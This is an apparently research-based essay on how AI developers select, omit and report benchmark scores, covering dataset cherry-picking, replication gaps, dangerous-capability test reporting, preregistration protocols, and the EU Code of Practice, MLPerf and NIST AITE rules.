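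Outsiders can also estimate the missing scores from the published ones, because models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. In *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026) collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model accounted for over 90% of the variation on the benchmarks that models shared. When the researchers hid some of the scores and predicted them from the rest, half of the predictions were within 4.6 points of the actual scores.

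Suppose this method predicts an average of 70% on the nine missing benchmarks. The estimated mean over all 15 would then be 74%, which is far more informative than a range from 32% to 92%. But the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid were all public. If a developer withholds a score because it was disappointing, the prediction will be too high. If the nine withheld scores average 10 points below their predictions, the true mean is 68%.

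All of these calculations also depend on which 15 benchmarks someone counts as relevant, and there is no agreed list.

### What developers highlighted in 2025

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded which benchmarks developers chose to show. They used Chatbot Arena rankings and a Stanford University list of notable models to select 11 prominent developers, seven American or European and four Chinese. They read the main announcement for each of the 139 models these developers released in 2025 and noted every benchmark it mentioned. The announcements mentioned 231 benchmarks in total, and 27 mentioned none.

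Most of the benchmarks (146, or 63.2%) were used by only one developer each, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in just one release. The most frequently highlighted benchmark, a set of problems from the 2025 AIME mathematics competition, appeared in 46.8% of the announcements, so two announcements picked at random would both include it only about 22% of the time. The tenth most common appeared in 24.5%, so two random announcements would share it about 6% of the time.

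A reader who compares two models by their announcements will therefore often find few or no benchmarks in common. Even when developers report the same benchmark, they don't always use it to support the same claim. LiveCodeBench is a coding benchmark, but only 53.7% of the releases that used it presented it as one, while others listed it under headings such as reasoning. Developers had also created or helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they tested their own models.

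The 63.2% figure doesn't prove that developers hide bad results. Baack and colleagues recorded the tests developers highlighted rather than all the tests they ran. They left out model cards and research papers, where many of the missing scores may appear. Their sample also included models that generate images, audio or video, which developers have no reason to test on the same benchmarks as text models. A benchmark released in November could not have appeared in a launch announcement from the previous March. Proving suppression would require evidence that a score existed and that the developer withheld it because of the result.

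### Results with only one source

Omissions would matter less if outsiders regularly tested the same models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined 101,955 published results on 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks from leaderboards, testing software and company reports. It found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party.

That party is often a leaderboard or another outsider. Results that came only from the developer were most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). So the 98.2% figure means that hardly anyone checks published results, not that developers supply nearly all of them.

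Reuel and colleagues report that scores differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of the pairings with results from several parties. Scores differed by that much in 94 (51.9%) of the 181 groups of results in which several organisations reported the same metric. The second figure is probably the better guide to what happens when someone repeats a test, but the sample is small, and organisations may be more likely to repeat tests whose results look doubtful.

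The 5% threshold also does not account for random error. With the 28-point standard deviation between runs used in earlier examples, two runs of the same model would differ by more than five points about half the time on a 30-question test, and less than a tenth of the time on a 198-question test. Some of the 94 disagreements may therefore be noise from short tests.

Readers usually can't find out what caused the rest. The audit checked 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings needed to repeat a run, such as sampling temperature and maximum output length, and the developers' entries contained none. Some developers may have described these settings in text that the database doesn't capture. *GardenBench* (2026) notes that outside researchers have sometimes got lower scores than developers reported, but without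 the settings, readers have a hard time telling whether the developer's score was too high or the outsider's setup was poor.

### How easily the choice of benchmarks changes the winner

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (2018) describes a deliberately bad way to classify time series, which are measurements taken at regular intervals. The method deletes the first quarter of every series, then compares the rest in the ordinary way. It clearly beat the same comparison without the deletion on 20 datasets picked from the archive, but performed poorly on the full archive. A reader who saw only the 20 results could not have known that someone had picked them after seeing the scores.

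*Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting* (Roque, Soares and colleagues, 2024) measured how many forecasting methods could benefit from a selective choice of datasets. The study ranked 13 methods by percentage error on more than a dozen standard datasets, then searched the possible small sets of datasets for the ones that gave each method its best rank. Papers in this field typically use three to six datasets.

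When four datasets were chosen to favor a method, 46% of the methods could come first and 77% could finish in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. Two neural-network methods, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, yet Informer could come first on a set of five datasets and TCN on a set of six. Doubling the datasets from three to six cut the risk of naming the wrong method as best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three.

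These percentages show what a determined researcher could do, not what researchers usually do, and they don't carry over directly to language models. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) found that changing the tasks in several kinds of machine-learning benchmark can significantly alter which method looks better. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that language-model benchmarks are closely related, so a weak model could hardly look like the best one on any broad selection of tests.

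The leading models, however, are close in general ability and have different strengths. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores on 38 benchmarks into one ability estimate per model, then checked where models did better or worse than predicted. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench, and at least one did worse than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. If two models have equal overall ability, swapping a few coding benchmarks for image benchmarks could therefore change which one scores higher.

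### Omissions from launch announcements

Documented cases are rare, because an outsider has to notice that something is missing. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) compares OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o with Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3. OpenAI's post included only six of the ten standard benchmarks in Anthropic's, and its selection differed from the one in OpenAI's own GPT-4 announcement. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the missing four, but reports no explanation from OpenAI. The omission is a good reason to run those four tests, but it isn't evidence of how GPT-4o would score on them.

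The same announcement had a clearer problem with MMLU, a benchmark it did include. It compared GPT-4o's score of 88.7%, obtained with a prompt that makes the model reason step by step, with rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. Tested the same way as the others, GPT-4o scored 87.2%, which cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4. The caption mentioned the prompt but didn't make clear that the other models were tested without it.

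A developer can also leave a strong rival out of its comparisons. Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the original GPT-4, using scores OpenAI had published a year earlier. OpenAI had since released GPT-4 Turbo, which beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with scores for both models. Anthropic mentioned higher reported scores for GPT-4 in a footnote, and Chan thinks Claude 3 was slightly better in practice, so the omission may not have misled readers much.

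OpenAI explained publicly and in detail why it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results, and anyone who suspects another motive can check the audit it published. It also advised rivals to drop the benchmark, which makes it less likely that OpenAI was only avoiding an unfavourable comparison.

### When a missing test makes a model look safer

In tests of dangerous capabilities, leaving out a test or running a weak one makes a model look less capable and therefore safer. Suppose a company promises extra safeguards if a model scores above 40% on any of six hacking tests, then reports only four of them, with a highest score of 25%. The highest score matters here, rather than the mean, because a single result above 40% triggers the safeguards. Across all six tests, the highest score could be anything from 25% to 100%, so the four published results can't show that the model is below the threshold.

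Readers can learn almost as little from a published test as from a missing one. If a model fails all 20 tasks in a test, its true success rate could still be as high as 14%. If the developer tests only the version with safeguards, which refuses dangerous requests, a low score shows that the safeguards work under test conditions, but not what the model could do for someone who gets around them.

The choice of analysis can also hide an effect. OpenAI tested whether GPT-4 helped experts and students with five tasks involved in making a biological weapon. According to Chan, experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and students on three. OpenAI treated the tasks as separate experiments, made the significance threshold for each five times as strict, and reported no significant effect. Chan argues that the tasks are parts of one process, and that adding the results together gives a significant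 effect for experts.

The arithmetic supports Chan's point. Suppose each of the five results is 1.5 standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance about 13% of the time. None comes close to the 1% standard that the correction requires. But if the five results are independent, their sum is 3.4 standard errors above zero, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times. The results are probably correlated, because the same people did all five tasks, so the combined evidence would be weaker than this. The correction protects researchers against announcing an effect that isn't real, but in a safety test, missing a real effect may be the more serious mistake.

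Developers usually report such tests in system cards, which are technical documents about a model's abilities and risks. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks among their 231, but they excluded system cards, so developers may still have run safety tests. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, and lists selective testing and disclosure among the problems with current reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared recent reports with that standard and found large differences between developers. Many gave some basic information about elicitation, but often not enough for readers to judge how close the score was to the model's real ability.

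Developers have a legitimate reason for some of these gaps, because sample questions or detailed results could help someone build a weapon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises to publish its evaluations while limiting information hazards and protecting commercially sensitive information. These exceptions are so broad that a reader can't tell whether a result is missing because it is dangerous, it is commercially awkward or nobody ran the test.

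A developer can partly solve this by showing the results to a few trusted outsiders. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) describes several levels of access. At the lowest level, the developer only makes statements about its internal tests, including any conflicting results. At a higher level, it shares full transcripts, which let outside evaluators verify the results and spot poor methods. The developer can remove hazardous details that don't affect the result, or restrict who may read the report. This kind of access can also establish whether a developer ran a test and withheld the score, which outside testing can't do.

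### Good reasons for leaving tests out

Saturation is the most common good reason to drop a benchmark. When the leading models all score about the same, the remaining differences are mostly noise and errors in the answer key, as with the 0.4-point gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on MMLU. A developer that drops such a benchmark hides very little about its best model. The benchmark may still be useful for testing small models or checking that an update hasn't made a model worse.

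Cost is a good reason for small organisations to run and publish few tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) looked at 12 organisations supported by the Indian government's AI programme. Only one, Sarvam AI, had published a broad set of results, and ten had published none in the eight areas the survey covered. It seems more likely that most of the ten lacked money, staff or a finished model than that all of them were hiding bad scores.

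Cost is a poor excuse for a leading developer to leave out tests. Asgari and colleagues estimate that running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks with GPT-5.2 Codex costs $225. The 54-benchmark experiment described earlier cost about $19,000 for each combination of model and scaffold, with three runs of every task. Some launches already include over 40 benchmarks. Cost matters more during development, when a company may test hundreds of versions.

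Known errors are another good reason to leave out a test, although developers don't always act on them. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions. Baack and colleagues found that more than 60% of that year's mentions of the benchmark came after the report. The benchmark was still new and spreading in 2025, so the report may have slowed its adoption but clearly didn't stop it.

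### Smaller test sets chosen in the open

An evaluator who can't run every test can choose a smaller set by a published rule. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for the five benchmarks that best predict a model's scores on the others. With GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1, the typical error was 3.93 points. A cheaper set gave 4.55. Both figures somewhat understate the error, because the benchmarks were chosen using the same scores they were then used to predict, and the five known scores were counted as predictions with no error. A stricter test on 27 models used only older models' scores and five random results from each new model, and its typical error was 4.83 points.

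These predictions are accurate enough to place a model roughly, but not to separate models with similar scores. They put two models in the right order 92.1% of the time when the true gap was at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across gaps of any size. They also can't reveal an unusual weakness, and finding one is often the reason for running a specialised test.

Choosing benchmark items at random is unbiased but imprecise. A score from 100 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks has a standard error of about 4 points. Asgari and colleagues did better by grouping the tasks by features such as software project and description length, then taking tasks from each group in turn. For GPT-5.2 Codex, 100 tasks chosen this way gave a score within 0.8 points of the full result and cut the cost from $225 to $47. That is one favourable case, but the method also had the lowest typical error on five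 of the ten benchmarks they studied.

A different rule may be better if only the ranking matters. Tasks that every agent solves, or that none solve, don't help to rank them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends tasks of medium difficulty. It measured how closely the ranking on a small set of tasks matched the full ranking, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation. Random sets did well on average, but their worst match was −0.19, on SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming. The worst match for medium-difficulty sets was 0.56, also on SciCode, which has only a handful of such tasks. Medium-difficulty sets are unsuitable for estimating scores because they leave out the easy and hard tasks.

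Choosing datasets carefully doesn't always help. Gusev and Zaytsev (2026), in *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter*, found that five well-chosen datasets out of 112 gave nearly the same ranking of time-series methods as the full set, with a correlation of 0.95. For recommendation systems, where they had 30 datasets, their selection methods were hardly better than random choice.

All of these methods have settings, and someone could try many combinations and keep the one that favours a particular model. For this reason, *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs* (2026) recommends that benchmark owners fix and publish the full settings before testing. It also warns that heavy pruning may remove tests of rare but important abilities. A small test set is therefore a bad choice for safety testing, where one task that a model unexpectedly solves may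 matter more than all the others.

### Tables of missing results and independent reruns

To find suspicious gaps, an outsider can make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and note in each cell who reported the score or what reason the developer gave for leaving it out. An empty cell is little reason for suspicion by itself, because most cells will be empty. In the table that Zeng and Papailiopoulos compiled, only 23.3% of the cells contained a score, even after they had removed the models and benchmarks with the fewest results.

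A missing result deserves more attention if the benchmark appeared in the developer's previous announcement or if several rivals report it. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) offers a simple way to choose which benchmarks to compare. It collected the benchmarks in five developers' 2026 release reports and kept those that appeared in at least two. This avoids blaming a developer for skipping a test that only one competitor uses.

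The next step is to check whether bad results are more likely to be missing. *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier* (2026) did a similar check for missing computing cost figures in 1,122 cases where research compared an AI method with an existing one. Studies in which the AI method won were no more or less likely than the others to give these figures (*p* = 0.81). The check is harder for benchmarks, because nobody outside the company knows a missing score until someone runs the test.

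Ho and colleagues found no statistically significant sign of strategic reporting in the benchmark scores they collected, which is some evidence against widespread suppression. But they had only 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Independent reruns would give a stronger test. An auditor could pick 20 missing results and 20 published ones at random, run all 40 tests on one harness, and compare each score with a prediction from the model's other results. The published group serves as a control because a harness that generally gives low scores will push both groups below their predictions. If developers withhold bad results, the missing group will fall further. With typical prediction errors of 4.6 points, 40 reruns would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference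 between the groups. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that a few predictions are far off, so a real audit would need somewhat more than 40 reruns.

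## Rules that fix the tests in advance

An audit like this finds a withheld score only after the launch, and only if someone pays for the reruns. A protocol written before testing could prevent many omissions, because everyone would know which scores to expect. Developers would also find it harder to publish only the best of several runs or pick the harness that suits their model.

### What a protocol has to fix

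A developer that promises only to run a certain coding benchmark still has many choices to make. The table lists eight of them, with an example of how a plan could settle each one.

| Choice | Example entry in the plan | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | This benchmark and five others, all named | Reporting only the wins |
| Items | All 500 | Leaving out hard items |
| Harness version | Digest of each test image, version number of the scaffold | Picking the harness that suits the model |
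| Budget | 100 million tokens and six hours per item | Raising the limits for one model only |
| Number of runs | Three per item, averaged | Publishing the best run |
| Stopping rule | Stop after the third run; repeat a run only if the test machine crashes | Stopping while ahead |
| Analysis | Share of items solved, with a 95% interval; refusals count as failures | Choosing the measure after seeing the results |
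| Publication | All six scores within 30 days | Withholding the losses |

If an evaluation involved eight choices, each with just two reasonable options, there would be 256 ways to run it. Many of them would give similar scores, so the best of the 256 scores would be less inflated than the best of 256 independent tries. Readers couldn't tell how much less.

The stopping rule is easy to overlook. Suppose a developer compares its model with an equally good one after every 100 items of a 500-item test, and stops as soon as its own model has a statistically significant lead at the usual 5% level. A single comparison at the end would produce such a lead by chance 2.5% of the time. Checking five times raises that to about 7%, even if each comparison is calculated correctly.

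The plan also has to name the model version. Otherwise a company could run the planned tests on 27 versions and publish the complete results for only one.

### The six phases of PREP-Eval

Researchers in medicine and psychology often deposit their plan in a time-stamped repository before they collect data, a practice called preregistration. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues, 2026) adapts this practice to AI evaluations. Its protocol has six phases, and registration comes at the end of the third.

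1. **Goals.** The evaluators write down why they are testing, what system they are testing and what would count as success, including how precise the result must be. They also list their resources, constraints and risks.
2. **Design.** They survey the available methods, choose some and justify the choice. A benchmark's popularity isn't enough of a reason. They also specify the analysis.
3. **Plan.** They write a timetable and a list of outputs, collect comments, and submit everything so far to a time-stamped repository. The registration can be public or private.
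4. **Data collection.** They run a small pilot if they need one, then the full test, and clean the data.
5. **Analysis.** They explore the data, carry out the planned analysis and check how uncertain the results are.
6. **Conclusions.** They interpret the results, review what went wrong, decide what to do next and file a final report next to the original plan.

Evaluators may depart from the plan as long as they document and explain each change in the final report. This is sensible because a pilot may reveal faults in the test, such as a missing software library or an ambiguous instruction. But an explanation alone doesn't rule out that evaluators made the change to influence the results. A change is most credible if the evaluators made it before they saw any scores and applied it to every model.

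By that standard, two steps in PREP-Eval need care. The pilot comes after registration, so evaluators who pilot on items they later score can adjust the prompt to suit those items. In the fifth phase, evaluators explore the data before the planned analysis and may adjust the analysis if they see unexpected patterns. They should therefore also publish the result of the original analysis. If the planned method gives 62% and the revised one 68%, readers can then judge whether the evaluators' explanation for the change justifies the six-point difference.

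A long plan can also leave researchers too much choice. One of Carro and colleagues' examples compares two face recognition systems on five measures, such as accuracy and sensitivity, and checks for differences by race, gender and age. Five measures and three characteristics already make 15 comparisons. If the systems were equally good and the comparisons independent, there would be a 54% chance of at least one significant difference. The real chance is lower because the measures overlap. The plan should name one comparison as the main result, so that nobody can choose it later.

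A dishonest evaluator could also register the plan after finishing the study. Carro and colleagues hope to discourage this by having outsiders comment on the plan, since an evaluator who had already finished the study couldn't make even a small change that a reviewer required. This works only if the reviewer can insist on changes.

The protocol is mainly for small and medium-sized teams, and Carro and colleagues advise against using it for very short deadlines, purely exploratory work and well-established routine tests. They demonstrate it on five published studies and one hypothetical case. These examples show that the forms fit real evaluations, but not that teams report more honestly when they use them.

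### Evidence that registration works

Carro and colleagues write that registration helps prevent selective reporting in other fields and tends to reduce false positives. Some of the works they cite support this better than others. One, a 1995 analysis of clinical trials by Schulz and colleagues, appeared about ten years before leading medical journals began to require registration, so it can't have measured the effect of that requirement.

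Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared ordinary psychology papers with registered reports, for which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

The gap is too large to be chance, but registration alone may not explain it. The journal's promise to publish may matter as much as the researchers' commitment to a plan, and researchers may choose this format for riskier ideas. AI companies have no comparable obligation to publish disappointing scores. Carro and colleagues don't measure the effect of registration in AI, so the argument for using it there relies on the incentives being similar.

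Companies could also easily exploit registration, because researchers can often keep a registered plan hidden until they decide to reveal it. A company could register ten plans for ten sets of benchmarks, run them all, and reveal only the plan that led to the best results. A registry could prevent this by immediately showing how many plans each company has registered and revealing their contents on a fixed date.

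### Guidance, codes and what they require

The main official documents on AI testing are voluntary, and they mostly leave the choice of tests to the evaluator.

NIST AI 800-2 covers how to choose benchmarks, run them and report the results. NIST announced the initial public draft in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, and invited comments until 31 March. A guide from July still cites the draft, so NIST had apparently not published a final version by then. Princeton University commented that NIST should treat repeated runs as a basic requirement of a protocol instead of an optional setting. Even if NIST agrees, following the guidance will be voluntary.

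The July guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The Network wrote it for outside evaluators who use existing automated tests. The guide calls preregistration best practice. Evaluators should document, review and approve the experiments, and even draft reports of the results, before they start setting up the model for testing. This closes the gap that PREP-Eval leaves to reviewers, because an evaluator who doesn't have access to the model yet can't have tested it in secret.

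The guide also tells evaluators to label each log as a debugging, development or final run, and to number each version of an evaluation. Those records would let an auditor check that the published score came from the run the plan specified.

The EU's rules come closest to an obligation. The AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a voluntary Code of Practice describes one way to fulfil them. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers model evaluations. Companies that sign the Code commit to:

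- tests with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility
- elicitation at least as good as the relevant misusers could manage
- enough time for the testers, with 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most tests
- independent outside evaluators, in addition to the company's own

The last commitment has two exceptions. A company may go without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds none who are qualified, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. It may also do so if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. Among other conditions, the new model's scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks must be no more than negligibly higher than the old model's. A weak prompt or an old budget limit could therefore lower a model's score and help exempt it from outside testing. The Code requires a safety margin for measurement error but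 doesn't specify how large.

Appendix 3 names no specific benchmarks. Elsewhere, the Code requires companies to describe in advance when during development they will run lighter tests and how much risk they will accept. It therefore fixes when a company tests and what it does about the results more firmly than which tests it runs.

The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it. But the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers can demonstrate compliance in ways other than following the Code. Even Appendix 3 is therefore not compulsory.

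Some proposals would go further. Princeton University points out that aircraft systems must meet set reliability targets before they enter service, and suggests that similar thresholds could inform decisions to deploy AI. Carro and colleagues suggest that regulators such as the EU's AI Office could adopt a standard for reporting plans in advance. A mandatory version of either would have to specify who chooses the tests, which the voluntary documents leave open.

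### Required tests in MLPerf

MLPerf shows how rules can specify tests in detail. It is a family of benchmarks, started in 2018, that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. MLCommons, a consortium with more than 125 members and affiliates, operates the benchmarks.

Each benchmark's specification defines the exact model, input data, preprocessing and required accuracy, according to AIwire (2025). Companies that follow the specification enter the closed division, where results are directly comparable. Those that want to change more can enter the open division.

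For benchmarks that measure how fast systems run models, a 2024 version of the MLCommons submission rules makes the model final 14 weeks before the deadline and the code final nine weeks before. Submitters receive the random seeds for the software that sends the queries only a week before the deadline, so they have little time to tune their systems to a particular order of queries.

A submission includes the code, the set-up scripts and the logs. For products already on sale, it must also identify the software precisely enough for others to reproduce the result. For many benchmarks, submitters must run extra compliance tests and explain any possible problems these reveal.

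Each company must then review at least one other submission, and any objection must cite the lines of code and the rule they break. A committee settles disputes by consensus or by a vote. Each company has one vote, even in disputes that involve it. MLCommons accepts this conflict of interest because the rivals on the committee balance one another. A submitter that loses must fix the problem, move to the open division or withdraw. MLCommons publishes all the remaining results at the same time, and members can challenge a result afterwards.

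Two other MLCommons rules would be useful for AI models. A company may submit results for hardware that isn't on sale yet, but it must later submit the finished product and match the earlier performance, or MLCommons marks the first result as invalid. A similar rule for language models would deter a developer from testing one version and releasing another. The *MLPerf Results Messaging Guidelines* also require anyone who quotes a result to give the benchmark version and division in a footnote, and to say so if MLCommons didn't verify the result. If the score tables published with new models had such footnotes, readers could at least see which scores came from different setups.

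But MLPerf doesn't stop selective reporting. Submitters receive a summary of the results half an hour after the deadline and can withdraw any of their own for the next 19 days. A company can therefore compare itself with its rivals and remove its worst results before the public sees anything. The deliberations are confidential, and MLCommons later deletes the private copy of the submissions. Publishing a list of withdrawn entries would solve most of this problem.

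MLPerf can also reuse its tests more safely than a capability benchmark can. In the closed division everyone runs the same model and the score measures speed, so there are no secret answers to leak. Companies can still tune their hardware for the listed models, and the organisers have to keep the list current. The 2024 rules allow at most two new benchmarks per round. However, insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf Inference v5.1 Benchmark Results* (2025) reports that the September 2025 round added three, six months after the previous round.

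### NIST's sealed tests

NIST has started a programme called AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) for tests whose answers could leak. Under the procedure described in its July road map (NIST, 2026), a data provider gives NIST a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. A model provider then submits a model, and NIST runs it on the dataset. The developer never receives the questions, which avoids the usual problem of sending private test items to a company's servers.

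NIST's *AITE Overview* promises to post results for every submitted system and to name the organisation that submitted it. A developer therefore can't withdraw a bad score, as it could in MLPerf, and readers can see how many versions it submitted.

The first three tests all combine images with text:

- **Quantum dots.** These are tiny semiconductor structures that trap single electrons. The model looks at part of a measurement chart and estimates the probability that it shows one dot, two or none. There are 641 trials.
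- **Genomics.** The model sees a picture of DNA sequencing data with a list of supposed genetic variants, and decides whether the list is entirely correct. There are 10,000 trials.
- **Public safety.** The model decides whether three video frames show an emergency or similar event. There are 3,000 trials.

NIST's genomics specification (2026) works much like a preregistered plan. It fixes the task, the data, the scoring procedure, the method for calculating uncertainty and one primary measure, which is the average of the rates at which the model accepts wrong lists and rejects correct ones. But it doesn't fix the sampling temperature or the number of runs per image.

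In August 2026, NIST's *AITE Test Results* listed a single system, "Example Model 1". Its average error on the genomics test was 56%, with a 95% interval from 55% to 57%. A program that always accepted the list or tossed a coin would average 50% error by this measure, so the model was reliably worse than guessing. It may have consistently misread the pictures, or the harness may have swapped the two answers, and someone should check the logs before drawing conclusions about the model. The quantum dot result may have a similar problem. If NIST averages the squared error over the three probabilities and each chart has one correct label, giving each label a probability of one-third would score 0.22, better than the model's 0.27.

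NIST lists the example model as submitted on 1 May, four weeks before the date on the genomics specification. That is harmless for a demonstration, but for a real entry the specification has to come before the submission.

NIST's *FAQs* warn against expecting results on these few tasks to carry over to new data and tasks. The genomics images, for example, come mainly from difficult regions of the genome, so an error rate on them is a poor guide to the error rate elsewhere. Participation is voluntary, and companies that treat their best models as trade secrets may be reluctant to submit them. In the first phase, NIST will accept only a very limited number of additional tests and models.

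### A required test is a repeated test

A good rule has to set out in advance how a test will change. If every developer has to run the same named test, they will all prepare for it. Its items will lose their value through reuse, and its harness and limits will become outdated as models improve. But if the organiser can change the test at any time, someone could drop a test because a favoured model did badly.

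An evaluator can declare the source of the test items but keep the items hidden. The rule might specify 500 bugs drawn at random from those reported in a published list of 200 software projects after the developer submitted its model. The developer knows the population but not the items, so it can prepare only by making its model better at that kind of bug, which is what the test should reward. Before testing, the evaluator can publish a cryptographic digest of the file of items to prove later that nobody swapped any.

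Fresh draws make comparisons less precise. With the values used in earlier examples, if two models each solve about 70% of 500 items, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 1.8 points when they are tested on the same items, but 2.9 points when each gets a separate draw. New items also need checking, and a hurried check would let in flawed ones like those in SWE-bench Verified. The source of new items may also change, for example if AI tools start to fix all the easy bugs before anyone reports them.

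Organisers can also give each set of items an expiry date. A calendar date is simple, but the number of published scores is a better measure of how much reuse has weakened the test. In the coin-toss attack described earlier, the gain was about 0.32 × √(*k*/*n*) for *k* scores on *n* yes/no questions. To keep that gain below 3 points, an organiser could publish about 88 scores on a test of 10,000 questions, 26 on one of 3,000 and four on one of 500. These limits assume a deliberate attack, and the small gaps in the Kaggle competitions suggest that an organiser who trusts the entrants could allow many more.

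A new version also needs an overlap period, in which evaluators run every model on both the old test and the new one. Suppose they do this for ten models, and the changes in score have a standard deviation of 5 points. The average change is then accurate to about 1.6 points, which is good enough to join two halves of a long-term trend. But an evaluator who uses it to convert an eleventh model's old score will typically be wrong by about 5 points, so re-baselining is still necessary. The rules should also require developers to publish both scores during this period, because otherwise developers will quote the higher one.

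Finally, developers should be free to add tests. The required tests prevent developers from leaving out a bad result, and the extra ones can cover new abilities before the rules do. MLPerf's two divisions are a good model because readers can see at once which results followed the common specification. A developer will choose extra tests on which its model does well, so readers should give those scores less weight in a comparison.

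### Do uniform rules understate what a model can do?

Critics of uniform rules can cite evidence that a prompt, scaffold or budget that suits one model may hold another back. The Network's guide makes the same point about prompts. NIST's August 2026 draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, argues more broadly that AI has so many uses that organisations need assessments customised to their own goals.

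These are good arguments against giving every model identical settings, but a protocol can instead fix how those settings are chosen. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends always scoring answers the same way, but letting prompts and settings vary when the aim is to find out what a model can do. Evaluators should explore with a handful of items, tune the setup on 70–80% of the benchmark, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final score. Each model then gets a setup that suits it, and the tuning can't inflate the result.

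Setting items aside for tuning makes the final score less precise. With 500 items, only 100 to 150 remain for the final score. For a model that solves 70% of them, the standard error rises from 2.0 percentage points to between 3.7 and 4.6. The guide describes its percentages as a rule of thumb, and a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning.

Equal tuning budgets don't guarantee equal tuning, because a developer knows its own model better than an outsider does. Running every model on a small set of harnesses, as recommended earlier, would reveal some of the difference.

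The protocol could also set the token budget by a rule instead of a permanent limit of 10 million tokens. Evaluators would keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than one point or they reach a stated maximum cost, and they would publish the score at every step. If each tenfold increase adds 10 points, a doubling adds about 3, so they would continue. The limit would then rise as models improve, without a change to the rule.

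A developer may prefer a low score on a test for dangerous abilities, so it shouldn't choose the setup alone. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by requiring signatories to give testers access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. A uniform test is still useful as a minimum. Outside evaluators need to search for a setup that produces a higher score only if the model stays below the danger threshold with the standard one.
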